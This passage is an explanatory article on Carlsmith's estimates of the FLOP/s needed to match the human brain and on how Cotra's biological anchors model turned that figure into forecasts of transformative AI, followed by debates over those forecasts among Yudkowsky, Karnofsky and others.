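| Retina, from edge and motion detection | 10^12 to 10^15 | Incomplete, but perhaps a useful rough guide |
| Retina, from networks that predict spikes | 10^16 to 10^20 | Very weak evidence for more than 10^17 |
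| Visual cortex, low case | 10^13 to 10^14 | Weak evidence that the mechanistic range is not far too low |
| Visual cortex, middle case | 10^15 to 10^16 | Same as the low case |
| Visual cortex, high case | 3×10^16 to 3×10^17 | Same as the low case |
| Energy limit, 8-bit digital multiplication | 10^19 | Little weight, since analogue circuits may use less energy |
| Energy limit, one ATP molecule per FLOP | 10^20 | Probably more than enough |
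| Energy limit, 8 bits erased per FLOP | 10^21 | Very unlikely that more is necessary |
| Energy limit, one bit erased per FLOP | 7×10^21 | Very unlikely that more is necessary |
| Communication, compared with a V100 | at most 10^14 | Not vetted, little weight |
| Communication, compared with supercomputers | 10^16 to 3×10^17 | Not vetted, little weight |

The mechanistic range of 10^13 to 10^17 counted most. The visual cortex estimates covered nearly the same range and gave it weak support, while the energy limits made figures far above it look unlikely.

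Averaging earlier estimates would have given a higher figure. In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Sandberg cites a median of 10^18 FLOP/s for the estimates that AI Impacts had collected by 2015. Paul Thagard had reached about 10^21 by counting proteins, Jack Tuszynski by counting states of microtubules (protein tubes inside cells), and Tim Dettmers by including computation in dendrites. Carlsmith listed these three estimates but generally took the estimates he examined in detail more seriously.

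### Three separate claims

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do tasks as well as the human brain. The computer's program would not have to work anything like a brain.

He also put the chance that these tasks require more than 10^21 FLOP/s at less than 10%.

Finally, he gave a median of around 10^15 FLOP/s for running one particular type of brain model. That is also the amount he thought was probably enough to match the brain by some method, whether or not the method resembles the brain. Neither figure is an estimate of how many FLOP/s the brain "performs".

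He did not give a full set of unconditional probabilities, because the smallest sufficient amount of computing power depends on how efficient an algorithm can be in theory. He compared that question to asking how many FLOP/s superintelligent aliens would use to match human performance, and did not investigate it.

### The model behind the median

The model in the appendix must have a unit for every neuron in the human brain and a connection for every synapse, though it can contain other things too. These units and connections must also play roughly the same role in performing tasks as the real neurons and synapses do. Otherwise, a program could qualify by including an unused copy of the brain's wiring while a far more efficient component performed the tasks.

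Carlsmith chose this model because it best fits the mechanistic evidence. He admitted that the condition about playing the same part is imprecise, and said readers who think the question is ill-posed can ignore his answer. As in his mechanistic estimates, an idle synapse uses no FLOPs.

| Fewest FLOP/s that can run the model | Probability | What could put the answer in this range |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^13 | 15% | Very low firing rates, or less than one FLOP per spike through synapse |
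| 10^13 to 10^15 | 30% | About one FLOP per spike through synapse, with simple neurons |
| 10^15 to 10^17 | 30% | Extra computation for learning and dendrites |
| 10^17 to 10^21 | 20% | Updates at every timestep, very complex neurons, or an unknown mistake |
| Above 10^21 | 5% | A brain that is inherently hard to copy with digital arithmetic, or experts who are badly wrong |

The answer can be below 10^13 FLOP/s only if every part of the model needs little computation. For instance, a program that used one FLOP per firing decision could make fewer than 100 decisions per neuron per second. Carlsmith had a vague impression that many experts would consider this range too low. He still gave it a 15% probability, partly because one FLOP might cover several spikes if only a neuron's firing rate matters.

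The range from 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s also leaves little room for additional computation. A basic integrate-and-fire model of every neuron already takes 5×10^14 FLOP/s, half of the range's maximum. Carlsmith guessed that short-term changes at synapses take at least a few FLOPs per spike, which fits within the range only if the brain has fewer than about 3×10^14 spikes through synapses per second.

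Carlsmith saw little positive evidence for 10^17 to 10^21 FLOP/s, but the range spans four orders of magnitude and he expected a fair number of experts to choose a figure within it.

Only 45% of the probability is below 10^15, so the median is slightly higher. If the next 30% is spread evenly over its two orders of magnitude, the median is about 2×10^15, which is 10^15 to the nearest order of magnitude. By these numbers, 10^15 FLOP/s is slightly more likely than not to be too little for this model. It could still be more likely than not to suffice for the brain's tasks, because a program that works differently might need less.

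The table gives a 25% probability to figures above the mechanistic range and 15% to figures below it, although Carlsmith found the arguments for lower figures stronger. This is at least partly because the model must, by definition, have a unit for every neuron. That rules out modelling neurons in groups, which is one of the main ways to get below 10^13.

The median also does not show how much higher the requirement could be. A 95% chance of having enough computing power for this model would require 10^21 FLOP/s, about a million times the median. The mean is at least 5×10^19 FLOP/s, because the 5% chance of needing more than 10^21 contributes at least that much. Carlsmith did not consider the probabilities robust, and they were still changing late in the project.

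### Why "equivalent to the brain" does not fix a number

When he started, Carlsmith thought statements about the brain's FLOP/s might have an agreed meaning. He came to doubt this, and grouped the possible meanings into four categories. He tested definitions partly by applying them to a computer. A good definition should give 10^14 FLOP/s for a V100 GPU, because that is what the chip performs.

With no constraints on method, the equivalent is the fewest FLOP/s that could do the brain's tasks. This is a single number in principle, but it depends on the best possible algorithms, which nobody knows. It is also of limited use for predicting AI, since engineers may take a long time to find those algorithms.

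Requiring the program to be brain-like makes the best possible algorithm less important, but someone then has to decide how closely it must resemble the brain. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished between the task a system performs, the algorithm it uses and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. Asking for "the brain's algorithm" does not settle the question, because even a well-understood chip has several levels of algorithm. Carlsmith's example is a 6502 microprocessor running the video game *Donkey Kong*. A copy could reproduce the chip's transistors, its logic gates or only its overall architecture, and there is no single right choice.

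Nick Beckstead, who guided the project, suggested a stricter rule under which every state of the program must correspond to a state of the brain, and every step between states to a change in the brain. Carlsmith thought something like this might work, but the result may depend on which operations count as basic, since the rule does not apply to what happens inside them. His own choice to model the brain with a unit for every neuron is similar, and he acknowledged that it is arbitrary and vague.

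Findability constraints limit the question to programs that some process could produce. Carlsmith prefers the version based on the FLOP/s that the first human-built systems to do these tasks will use, because it is the most relevant to AI timelines. But that number depends on future research, training methods and data, and brain biology provides little evidence about any of them. Other versions consider programs that a search like evolution would find, or that an engineer as good as evolution would build. These versions are hard to define, and neuroscientists rarely think in such terms, so their opinions are hard to collect.

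The remaining category treats the brain as a computer and counts its operations per second. The count depends on what qualifies as an operation, since far more ion channels open and close each second than spikes pass through synapses. Converting either count into FLOP/s requires deciding how much detail a model needs, as the mechanistic method also does.

Carlsmith found another analogy with computers more promising. It measures a machine by the fewest FLOP/s that could do the most demanding useful task an arbitrarily skilled programmer could get the machine to do. For a V100 this gives 10^14 FLOP/s, because no programmer can get more arithmetic out of the chip than it performs. It is unclear what counts as programming a brain. How brains learn limits what talking to people and training them can achieve, while altering neurons directly could turn the brain into a different machine.

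### Whether the methods support one another

Agreement between methods is strong evidence only if an error in one would not also affect the others. The supercomputer comparison starts from the same count of spikes through synapses as the mechanistic method. The visual cortex estimates use different data, but Carlsmith made up some of the inputs. Amodei also suggested both the argument for one FLOP per spike and the comparison of image classifiers to the visual cortex.

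Using the energy limit to check the other methods is partly circular, because one of Carlsmith's reasons for trusting the limit was that those methods mostly gave lower numbers. He also trusted it because several experts were confident in it and their arguments about energy seemed plausible. These reasons would still carry some weight if his model of neurons were wrong, so the limit adds evidence of its own.

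Carlsmith also cited estimates by the engineer Eric Drexler, which do not depend on counting synapses. Drexler matched a speech recognition system that uses 10^9 FLOP/s to at least 0.1% of the brain, which gives at most 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He also matched a translation system that uses 10^11 FLOP/s to 1% of the brain, which gives 10^13 FLOP/s. Drexler concluded that a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s probably equals or exceeds the brain's capacity. Carlsmith had not vetted these figures, which rely on guesses about how much of the brain does each job.

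### How much depends on the choice of range

On a logarithmic scale, 10^15 is the exact middle of the mechanistic range, whose ends come from heavy rounding and a margin of 100 that Carlsmith chose. Changing the margin has little effect on a median taken from the middle of the range. A margin of 1,000 would raise the top of the range to 10^18 but the middle only to about 3×10^15.

The median depends much more on the assumption that idle synapses require no computation than on rounding. Counting computation for every synapse at every one-millisecond timestep raises the median to about 3×10^18 FLOP/s.

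The assumed firing rate can have a similar effect. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) estimates the brain's computation at 8.6×10^16 to 1.72×10^18 FLOP/s. It assumes that each neuron performs 1,000 to 10,000 operations, 1,000 to 2,000 times per second, which is the fastest a neuron can fire. With Carlsmith's average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, the same calculation gives about 10^13 to 10^15.

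Carlsmith gave 30% probability to the two orders of magnitude below 10^15 and 30% to the two above it, so his probabilities do not peak at 10^15, the median. That figure is a reasonable summary of his view because it is the middle of a wide range of possibilities, but the evidence does not single it out.

### Enough and required

A single working program can show that some amount of computing power is enough for a task. Showing that the task requires that amount is far harder, because it means ruling out every program that uses less.

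If one sound argument shows that 10^14 FLOP/s is enough and another shows that 10^17 is enough, then 10^14 is enough, so the two estimates shouldn't be averaged. A high estimate counts against 10^15 only if it casts doubt on the arguments for lower figures. The networks that predict the retina's spikes cast only some doubt on those arguments, because the networks might just be inefficient. Carlsmith noted in his shorter summary that the smallest sufficient amount could even be below every estimate in the table.

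One can also doubt that the brain's tasks require more than 10^21 FLOP/s and still believe that the brain's own way of doing them is that complex. Even if a faithful model of the brain took 10^22 FLOP/s, a better algorithm might do the same tasks with far less.

### How later authors quoted the figure

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) reports Carlsmith's "preferred estimate" as 10^15 FLOP/s for matching the brain's abilities "in a brain-like way". The passage keeps the condition attached to his median but leaves out the probabilities around it. The paper also uses the figure as a guide to how much computing power is sufficient for "human-level mindedness", whereas Carlsmith's estimate covers only the performance of tasks.

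*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, a 2023 entry in Open Philanthropy's essay contest, estimated that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s and treated this as the best guide to what human-level AI needs. It gave an 80% chance that the amount needed is within four orders of magnitude of the brain's. That range starts no lower than 10^16 FLOP/s, so the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith considered probably enough falls in the remaining 20%.

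*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, from May 2026, uses a figure of 10^16 FLOP/s for the brain, based on work by William Levy and Victoria Calvert and on Sandberg and Bostrom's study of brain emulation. This is only ten times Carlsmith's median, but it only weakly supports his estimate because both figures come from counting events at synapses as floating point operations.

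## How the biological anchors model used the figure

The biological anchors model used Carlsmith's figure to forecast when someone will be able to afford to train transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The research group Epoch AI describes the approach as treating computing power as a key bottleneck to AI progress. The approach requires estimating how much computation the training would take and when someone could pay for it.

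*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) combined six estimates of the training computation. Each starts from a quantity in biology, which Cotra called an anchor, such as the computation a brain does in a lifetime. She released the draft in September 2020, the same month as Carlsmith's review, and warned in the post *Draft report on AI timelines* that the numbers were "very much in flux".

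### From the brain to the size of an AI model

Cotra took 10^15 FLOP/s as her central estimate for the human brain. She described this as what the brain "performs", but for her forecast she needed only a rough idea of how large an AI system must be to do what people do.

Cotra's central estimate for the AI system is 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is one second of experience at human speed, however fast the computer runs. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A person would need about 3,000 years to read that much, so its training lasted about 3,000 subjective years.

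The system is ten times as large as the brain because Cotra expected the network designs of 2020 to be less efficient than the brain's. Christiano had briefly compared human technologies with their natural counterparts. The human versions typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run, and 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. Cotra thought the brain's FLOP/s resembled the energy used to run a technology, so her factor of ten is at the low end of Christiano's range for running energy. She allowed about three orders of magnitude of uncertainty on either side.

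Next she needed the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, because it determines how much data the system needs. A typical network does 1 to 100 FLOPs per parameter in each pass, meaning each time it processes an input. She expected 0.1 to 10 passes per second to be enough, because people read about four words a second and react in about a quarter of a second. Carlsmith's firing rates for synapses, the nearest thing in the brain to parameters, suggested a similar range.

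Together these ranges give 0.1 to 1,000 FLOPs per parameter per second, so a system running at 10^16 FLOP/s would have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. Cotra chose a ratio of about 30, somewhat above the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, because researchers would try to limit the number of parameters to reduce the data they needed. That gives 3×10^14 parameters, which is close to the number of synapses in the brain, although she derived it mainly from the proportions of existing networks.

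### Data and horizon length

Larger networks need more training data. Cotra estimated from theory and past results that the number of data points grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, so ten times as many parameters need about 6.3 times as much data. Her formula for training compute is:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^0.8

F is the FLOP per subjective second, P is the number of parameters and K is a constant of about 1,700. The number of data points is K × P^0.8. H, the effective horizon length, is the number of subjective seconds of experience in each data point.

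AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes Cotra's definition of the horizon length as how much data a model must process, on average, before it is clear whether a small change to the model has improved or worsened its performance. A network's prediction of the next word can be scored almost immediately, but its plan for a research project might take months to score, and the network would use computation the whole time.

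Cotra tried the formula on a smaller problem, training a system that can learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person can. She assumed a system between a bee and a mouse in size, with 3×10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, and a horizon of one hour:

data points: 1,700 × (3×10^9)^0.8 ≈ 6.5×10^10

training: 10^11 × 3,600 × 6.5×10^10 ≈ 2×10^25 FLOP

At the 2020 price of about 10^17 FLOP per dollar, this would cost around $200 million. She thought nobody had done it because the result wouldn't be worth the money.

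With 3×10^14 parameters, the same rule gives 6.5×10^14 data points, about two for each parameter. If each data point takes 32 seconds, training takes 2×10^32 FLOP. If each takes a year, training takes 2×10^38 FLOP. Cotra's reported medians are 2 to 20 times lower than such products of central values, presumably because she combined whole probability distributions.

The horizon length was her largest source of uncertainty, and she considered everything from one second to several years plausible. The case for long horizons starts with the fact that artificial networks learn far less efficiently than people. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, while professional players need a few years. An AI that can take over a wide range of jobs would probably have to learn new skills about as quickly as a person. Evolution seems to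 have selected for that ability over many generations, each lasting months or years. If training has to select for it in a similar way, it may also take months or years of experience to tell which of two similar systems learns better.

The horizon could turn out shorter for several reasons. Human overseers can reward behaviour that they expect to pay off later, much as parents praise a child for brushing its teeth. A network can separately learn the short steps that make up a long chain of reasoning. A system may also get by on its short-term skills. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's program, using a horizon of about two minutes, learned to beat strong players because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

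If training mixes horizons, the compute it needs depends heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's examples, the horizons run from one second to a billion seconds, each ten times the last. A fraction q of the data goes to the shortest horizon, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on. The average horizon is about 4.4 years when q is 0.2 and 15 minutes when q is 0.8. Training compute is proportional to the horizon, so the first case needs about 150,000 times as much. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, later research from Epoch AI, weakly concluded that the horizon is too hard to measure to be useful to forecasters in practice.

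### The six anchors

Three of the six anchors use this formula with different horizons. Cotra called them the neural network anchors and gave them a combined 65% of the weight. The table lists all six from least to most training computation. The medians are for training with 2020 algorithms, and the last column shows the effect of a tenfold higher brain figure.

| Anchor | Basis | Weight | Median training FLOP | If the brain figure rises tenfold |
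|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to about age 32 | 5% | 10^28 | 10 times as much |
| Short horizon | Network with horizons of 1 second to 17 minutes | 20% | 10^31 | About 63 times |
| Genome | Long horizon, but as few parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% | 3×10^33 | 10 times |
| Medium horizon | Network with horizons of 17 minutes to 12 days | 30% | 3×10^34 | About 63 times |
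| Long horizon | Network with horizons of 12 days to 32 years | 15% | 10^38 | About 63 times |
| Evolution | All computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10% | 10^41 | No direct effect |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that training takes more than even the evolution anchor suggests.

Cotra regarded the long-horizon anchor as a cautious default. It assumes an ordinary network somewhat larger than the brain, ordinary data requirements and no shortcuts for learning long-term skills. She thought there was about an 80% chance that this approach, or one needing less computation, would work. She gave the medium-horizon anchor the most weight because she expected some combination of shortcuts to shorten the horizon by two or three orders of magnitude, but not by five or six.

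#### Lifetime

The lifetime anchor uses the brain figure most directly. A person takes about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, to grow from a newborn to an adult at peak productivity:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Training AlphaStar, a game-playing program, had already taken about 10^23 FLOP. If AI systems learned as efficiently as children, a company could have matched the computation in a human upbringing for ten times what AlphaStar cost, or roughly $10 million.

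Cotra did not expect machines to learn as efficiently as people do. GPT-3 had been trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, yet it was far less useful than a person in almost any job that involves language. Babies may also be born with evolved knowledge, such as what a face looks like. And a lifetime of learning is more like manufacturing something than running it, and manufacturing is where human technology does worst in Christiano's comparison with nature. She therefore set the median a thousand times higher than the estimate for a human lifetime, at 10^27 FLOP.

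She then lowered the probability that small amounts of computation would suffice. If 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP were enough, some company would probably have trained such a system already, since the profits would be enormous. She ruled out anything below the 10^23 FLOP used to train AlphaStar and reduced the probability of amounts between that and 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and moved its median to 10^28. It removed about 10% of the short-horizon distribution and hardly affected the others.

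#### Genome

The genome anchor keeps the model's computing requirement at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, so it depends on the brain figure. But it takes the number of parameters from the human genome, which holds about 7.5×10^8 bytes. Evolution searched among compact genomes that build large brains rather than among all possible brains, and researchers might find a similarly compact description to search over. The horizon is long, between 1 and 32 years, but a model with so few parameters needs far less training data.

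Cotra was sceptical that anyone could design such a system soon. Each parameter would have to control millions of operations per second, compared with about 30 in her ordinary network. Her video game example also counts against it. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, and with one data point per byte, training a game-learning system this way would take about 3×10^23 FLOP, which would cost a few million dollars. But researchers had tried to build systems that learn quickly and had not come close to succeeding. She found the anchor more plausible as a guide to how much of an ordinary network's training needs a long horizon.

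#### Evolution

The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all animal brains over the roughly 10^16 seconds since neurons appeared. Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor was a tiny creature with about as much computing power as a nematode worm, 10^4 FLOP/s, and that about 10^21 of them were alive at any time:

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

Cotra used the human brain figure only as a comparison for the evolution anchor, not in the calculation itself. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, 7 billion people come to 7×10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the 10^25 she assumed for the worms. But the worm figure rests on a similar conversion, about one FLOP per second for each of some 7,500 synapses. If Carlsmith's estimate were too low because each synaptic event takes more computation than he thought, the evolution anchor would probably be too low as well, but an undercount of human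 synapses would not affect it.

Cotra thought training was unlikely to need more computation than evolution did. She estimated that AlphaStar used less computation than the world's brains did in a single second of evolutionary history. Judged by that count alone, it would be no more capable than the earliest jellyfish-like animals. Natural selection was also wasteful, because populations were as large as the environment could support and luck had a large effect on which animals survived. She gave a 10% probability that training would need more computation than evolution, but still considered 25% defensible.

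### From training compute to a date

To turn these amounts into dates, the model compares the compute training requires in each year with the most that anyone would be able and willing to buy. Three trends close the gap between the two over time.

Hardware gets cheaper. A dollar buys about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and the amount doubles every 2.5 years up to a limit of 10^24.

In the model, the most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and the cost doubles about every 2.5 years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. After that it grows with GDP, at 3% a year. Cotra based the 1% ceiling on a comparison with past state megaprojects. She judged that transformative AI might justify spending 1% of GDP a year for five years, with about a fifth of the total going to the final training run.

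As algorithms improve, the requirement itself halves every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. It can fall by at most a factor of 100 for the lifetime anchor (from 10^28 to 10^26 FLOP), 1,000 for the medium-horizon anchor and 100,000 for the evolution anchor.

The model produced a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI and roughly a 15% chance of it by 2036, according to Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. *Biological Anchors*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, gives the model's probabilities as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The model's probability for this century cannot exceed 90%, because Cotra assumed that nobody would reach transformative AI before 2100 if it took more computation than the evolution anchor.

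The range of dates is narrow compared with the range of training requirements, which spans more than 20 orders of magnitude according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*. This is because the trends are exponential. While all three continue, the gap between affordable and required training computation shrinks about tenfold every two and a half to three years, so even a large error in the requirement moves the date by only a few years. The dates therefore depend heavily on the trends, and the same comment reports that Cotra spent relatively little time on them.

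### What a tenfold change in the brain figure does

In the neural network anchors, the brain figure counts twice. If it rises tenfold, so does the FLOP per subjective second. The number of parameters rises tenfold too, and with it the amount of data:

10 × 10^0.8 = 10^1.8 ≈ 63

Cotra rounded this to two orders of magnitude. Under a later scaling result, discussed in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, data grows in direct proportion to parameters, so the increase is exactly 100-fold.

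A factor of 63 is about six doublings. For the medium-horizon anchor, hardware and spending each contribute 0.4 doublings a year and algorithms contribute 0.5. At the combined rate of 1.3, six doublings take less than five years. Once spending has reached its maximum share of GDP and algorithms can't improve any further, only cheaper hardware and economic growth remain. Together they contribute about 0.44 doublings a year, so six doublings take nearly 14 years.

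How far the median moves therefore depends on where it falls relative to the ceilings. The three anchors that require the least computation have 35% of the weight, so the overall median falls roughly in the middle of the medium-horizon anchor. The table below applies the three trends to that anchor alone. It starts from US GDP of about $21 trillion in 2020 and assumes each trend continues at full speed until it reaches its ceiling.

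| Brain figure (FLOP/s) | Training FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Training FLOP when affordable | Year affordable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 5×10^32 | 8×10^29 | 2039 |
| 10^15 | 3×10^34 | 3×10^31 | 2045 |
| 10^16 | 2×10^36 | 2×10^33 | 2057 |

The middle date is about five years earlier than Cotra's median, a gap to be expected from such a simple calculation. The differences between the rows are more informative than the dates. A tenfold higher brain figure delays the median by about 12 years, while a tenfold lower one makes it about six years earlier. The delay is longer because two of the three trends reach their ceilings by the late 2040s.

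Twelve years is a large shift for an error that would hardly have surprised Carlsmith. His mechanistic range spans four orders of magnitude, and moving the brain figure across it changes the neural network anchors' estimates of training compute by more than seven. That is close to the nine orders of magnitude between the shortest and longest horizons. The brain figure is therefore one of the model's most important inputs, although Cotra was more worried about horizons.

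The high end of the range matters even more. At 10^21 FLOP/s, a million times the central figure, the short-horizon anchor would be about 6×10^41 FLOP, which is above the median estimate for the whole of evolution. Nobody could afford that much computation this century at the rates of progress the biological anchors model assumes. Carlsmith gave a 5% chance that a model of the brain would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s. If it did, and AI needed about as much, the neural network anchors would offer almost no prospect of transformative AI before 2100.

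Much of the model's weight is on anchors that are less sensitive to the brain figure. The lifetime and genome anchors, which together have 15% of the weight, rise only in proportion to the figure, because neither bases its number of parameters or amount of data on the size of the brain. A tenfold increase in the figure raises them by a little over three doublings, so the delay is about half as long as for the more sensitive anchors.

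### Later users of the forecast

The model reached a wide audience, though it was released as a draft in four online documents. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) cites a survey by Clarke and McCaffary that asked people whose views on AI timelines they deferred to. Cotra's report came second, after the respondents' own "inside view". Ahuja and Schmidt suspected that most people who relied on the report took away rough dates rather than its exact outputs.

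Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders, did much to spread the biological anchors forecast. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2021 summary for lay readers on Cold Takes, he called it the forecast he found most informative, with some caveats. He was mainly interested in AI that could automate all the human work needed to speed up science. As in Cotra's report, the brain figure is a guide to how large such a system would have to be. In a later post, he argued that *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. An error of a factor of ten in the brain figure matters less for that purpose, because the bounds are many orders of magnitude apart.

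Ahuja and Schmidt also say that Cotra's report influenced a model by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, released in January 2023 as *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. The model estimates how long it will take to get from AI that can do 20% of the cognitive work people do to AI that can do all of it, and focuses on this more than on the date of the transition. One of its main inputs is the compute needed to train AI that can do all of this work, and Davidson drew on Cotra's anchors to estimate it.

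Davidson's model uses the brain figure indirectly, after it has been multiplied by assumptions about data and horizons. A tenfold increase in the figure could raise the training requirement by up to 63 times and delay the whole transition. The figure has less effect on how long the transition lasts, because that depends heavily on a separate guess about how many times more compute it takes to automate all cognitive work than to automate a fifth of it.

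## Forecasters' objections and how the forecast fared

Forecasters objected to three parts of the biological anchors model: the estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain, the inference from the brain to an AI system, and the trends in prices, spending and algorithms used to convert a training requirement into a date. They argued most about the inference from the brain to an AI system, but the largest error measured so far was in the trends.

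The brain figure drew the least criticism. In his 2022 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wondered whether Carlsmith had allowed enough for computation in dendrites, but thought the range was wide enough unless all the unknown errors were in the same direction. He also wrote that Moravec's figure of 10^13 operations per second was a hundredth of Cotra's, and that such a gap shifts a forecast by only a few years. This is true of Moravec's forecast, which used the figure once, but in Cotra's neural network anchors a hundredfold change in the brain figure changes the training requirement about 4,000-fold.

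Yudkowsky rejected Cotra's figure of 10^16 FLOP/s for a brain-sized network because he thought a skilled designer could build a mind as capable as a human's with fewer operations than the brain usefully performs. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do in parallel much of what a chip can do one step after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but a slow parallel machine can't always imitate a fast serial one. Carlsmith could accept all of this, since he claimed only that 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough. Yudkowsky also argued that the brain wastes nearly all its energy, but Cannell disputed this.

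### Yudkowsky's case against biological anchors

Yudkowsky published his critique in December 2021, mostly as an imaginary dialogue with earlier forecasters. He argued that the arrival of advanced AI depends on how much computing power people can buy, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they would need at each level of knowledge. In his view, only the first follows a trend that anyone can plot. He argued that the brain provides a single data point about the third, and that it comes from natural selection, which works nothing like human engineering.

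Yudkowsky illustrated this with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because everyone knows that brains and chips use energy differently. They also use computation differently, but he thought that comparing computation seems more reasonable only because people know less about how a brain or a future AI would use it.

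Earlier forecasts of this kind had failed. In 1988 Moravec predicted that supercomputers would reach 10^13 operations per second by about 2010, and that AI as capable as a person would arrive at around the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but AI that capable did not arrive. By 2006 someone had estimated the total computation in the evolution of the brain at about 10^43 operations. This included the computation needed to create a mind, which Moravec had left out, but it assumed that engineers would search as wastefully as evolution. Yudkowsky saw Cotra's model as another such correction, with the same underlying mistake.

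Yudkowsky thought the real unknown was the algorithm. At the rate of algorithmic progress in Cotra's model, methods would have improved about 50-fold between 2006 and 2021, so researchers using 2006 methods should have been able to match the AI of 2021 with 50 times as much computing power. Yudkowsky found this absurd, because in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks more than a few layers deep. He expected further changes in method that a steady rate of progress could not represent.

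He also thought Cotra's date was too late. He argued that designers who know nothing about minds might have to repeat evolution's search, but that knowing a great deal might reduce the computation needed to little more than one brain uses. In his view, gradient descent had already brought the requirement about ten orders of magnitude below that of evolution's search, and he expected new discoveries to reduce it further.

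This argument is in tension with the rest of the critique, because if biological estimates reveal almost nothing about the date, they can't show that 2050 is too late. Yudkowsky had his imaginary opponent raise this point, and he partly conceded it. He then said that the method was uninformative and that he had separate reasons for expecting AI before 2050.

### Replies about bounds and algorithms

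Karnofsky answered that Cotra had assumed only that once someone can afford to train a brain-sized network, somebody will plausibly have built transformative AI either that way or in some cheaper way. If someone discovered a better method, her date would be too late, but it would still serve as a rough upper bound.

Cotra had treated the result as a central estimate. She expected the model to be too optimistic about the next few years, when a lack of data or thorough testing could hold up a project that had enough computing power. She expected it to be too pessimistic about the 2070s, because researchers would probably have found an entirely different route by then.

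The bound holds only if the compute-intensive route works, and Yudkowsky thought it probably would not. He suspected that a network built like GPT-3 and scaled up to brain size would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Karnofsky disagreed about scaling, one of the few points in the debate that later events could settle. He thought something fairly close to that design was a strong contender, given enough computing power and a few decades of further work.

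Karnofsky replied separately to the comparison with watts. He would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI systems had improved steadily as they used more power, matched insects' abilities at about an insect's power use, and begun to recognise objects and speech as their power use approached a brain's. He thought roughly the same was true of computation. His case for the brain figure therefore rested on an observed link between computation and ability, which does not require brains and machines to compute in the same way.

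Readers of the exchange asked why such a link should hold across different algorithms. Carl Shulman, a researcher with ties to Open Philanthropy, argued that computing power probably explained more of the progress in AI than the number of researchers did, because it had grown by many orders of magnitude and their number by only a few. According to Astral Codex Ten, Vanessa Kosoy questioned whether any reasonable amount of extra computation would let old game-playing methods match AlphaGo, or early chatbots match GPT-3.

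Mark Xu replied that each algorithm benefits from more computation within a certain range, beyond which the gains shrink. A new algorithm may be only modestly better than an old one within the old one's range. Its main advantage is that it keeps improving with amounts of computation that the old one could not use. On this view, researchers find a suitable algorithm fairly soon after the hardware for it becomes available, so hardware is a reasonable guide to timing.

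Christiano tested the idea on computer chess. With modern algorithms, a team could have won the 1995 world computer championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a factor of 1,000. But algorithms matter much more for reaching the standard of play of 2015, because the programs of 1995 could hardly have reached it on any hardware. The result favours Shulman for tasks that existing methods can already do. Transformative AI was not such a task in 2020, so the second comparison, which favours Yudkowsky, fits it better.

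In another thread, a sceptic asked why anyone should believe the neural network anchors when a brain-sized network might not perform like a brain. A defender of the model agreed that these anchors deserved less weight than Cotra gave them, but said that her framework did not depend on them. A user can replace the brain-based estimate with any distribution for the training requirement and still get a date by comparing it with a budget.

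### Suspicion about the date

Yudkowsky also cited Platt's Law, a half-serious rule that forecasters always place advanced AI 30 years in the future. Cotra's median of 2052 was 32 years away, but Moravec and Kurzweil had each looked only 22 years ahead. Matthew Barnett fitted a trend to past forecasts collected by AI Impacts, which implied that a forecast made in 2020 would be more than 30 years out. Without the forecasts of dates after 2100, the median forecast was 25 years out. Karnofsky added that if either his own expectations or Yudkowsky's were right, "a few decades" had been a good answer for several decades.

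Alexander was uneasy about the date for a similar reason. The anchors' training requirements differ by up to 17 orders of magnitude in his summary, yet four of the six gave dates within 20 years of 2050. The median forecast on the website Metaculus was 2052, and a survey of 352 AI experts had given 2062. The model's exponential trends account for some of this agreement, so it is weak evidence either that 2050 is right or that anyone adjusted the numbers to reach it.

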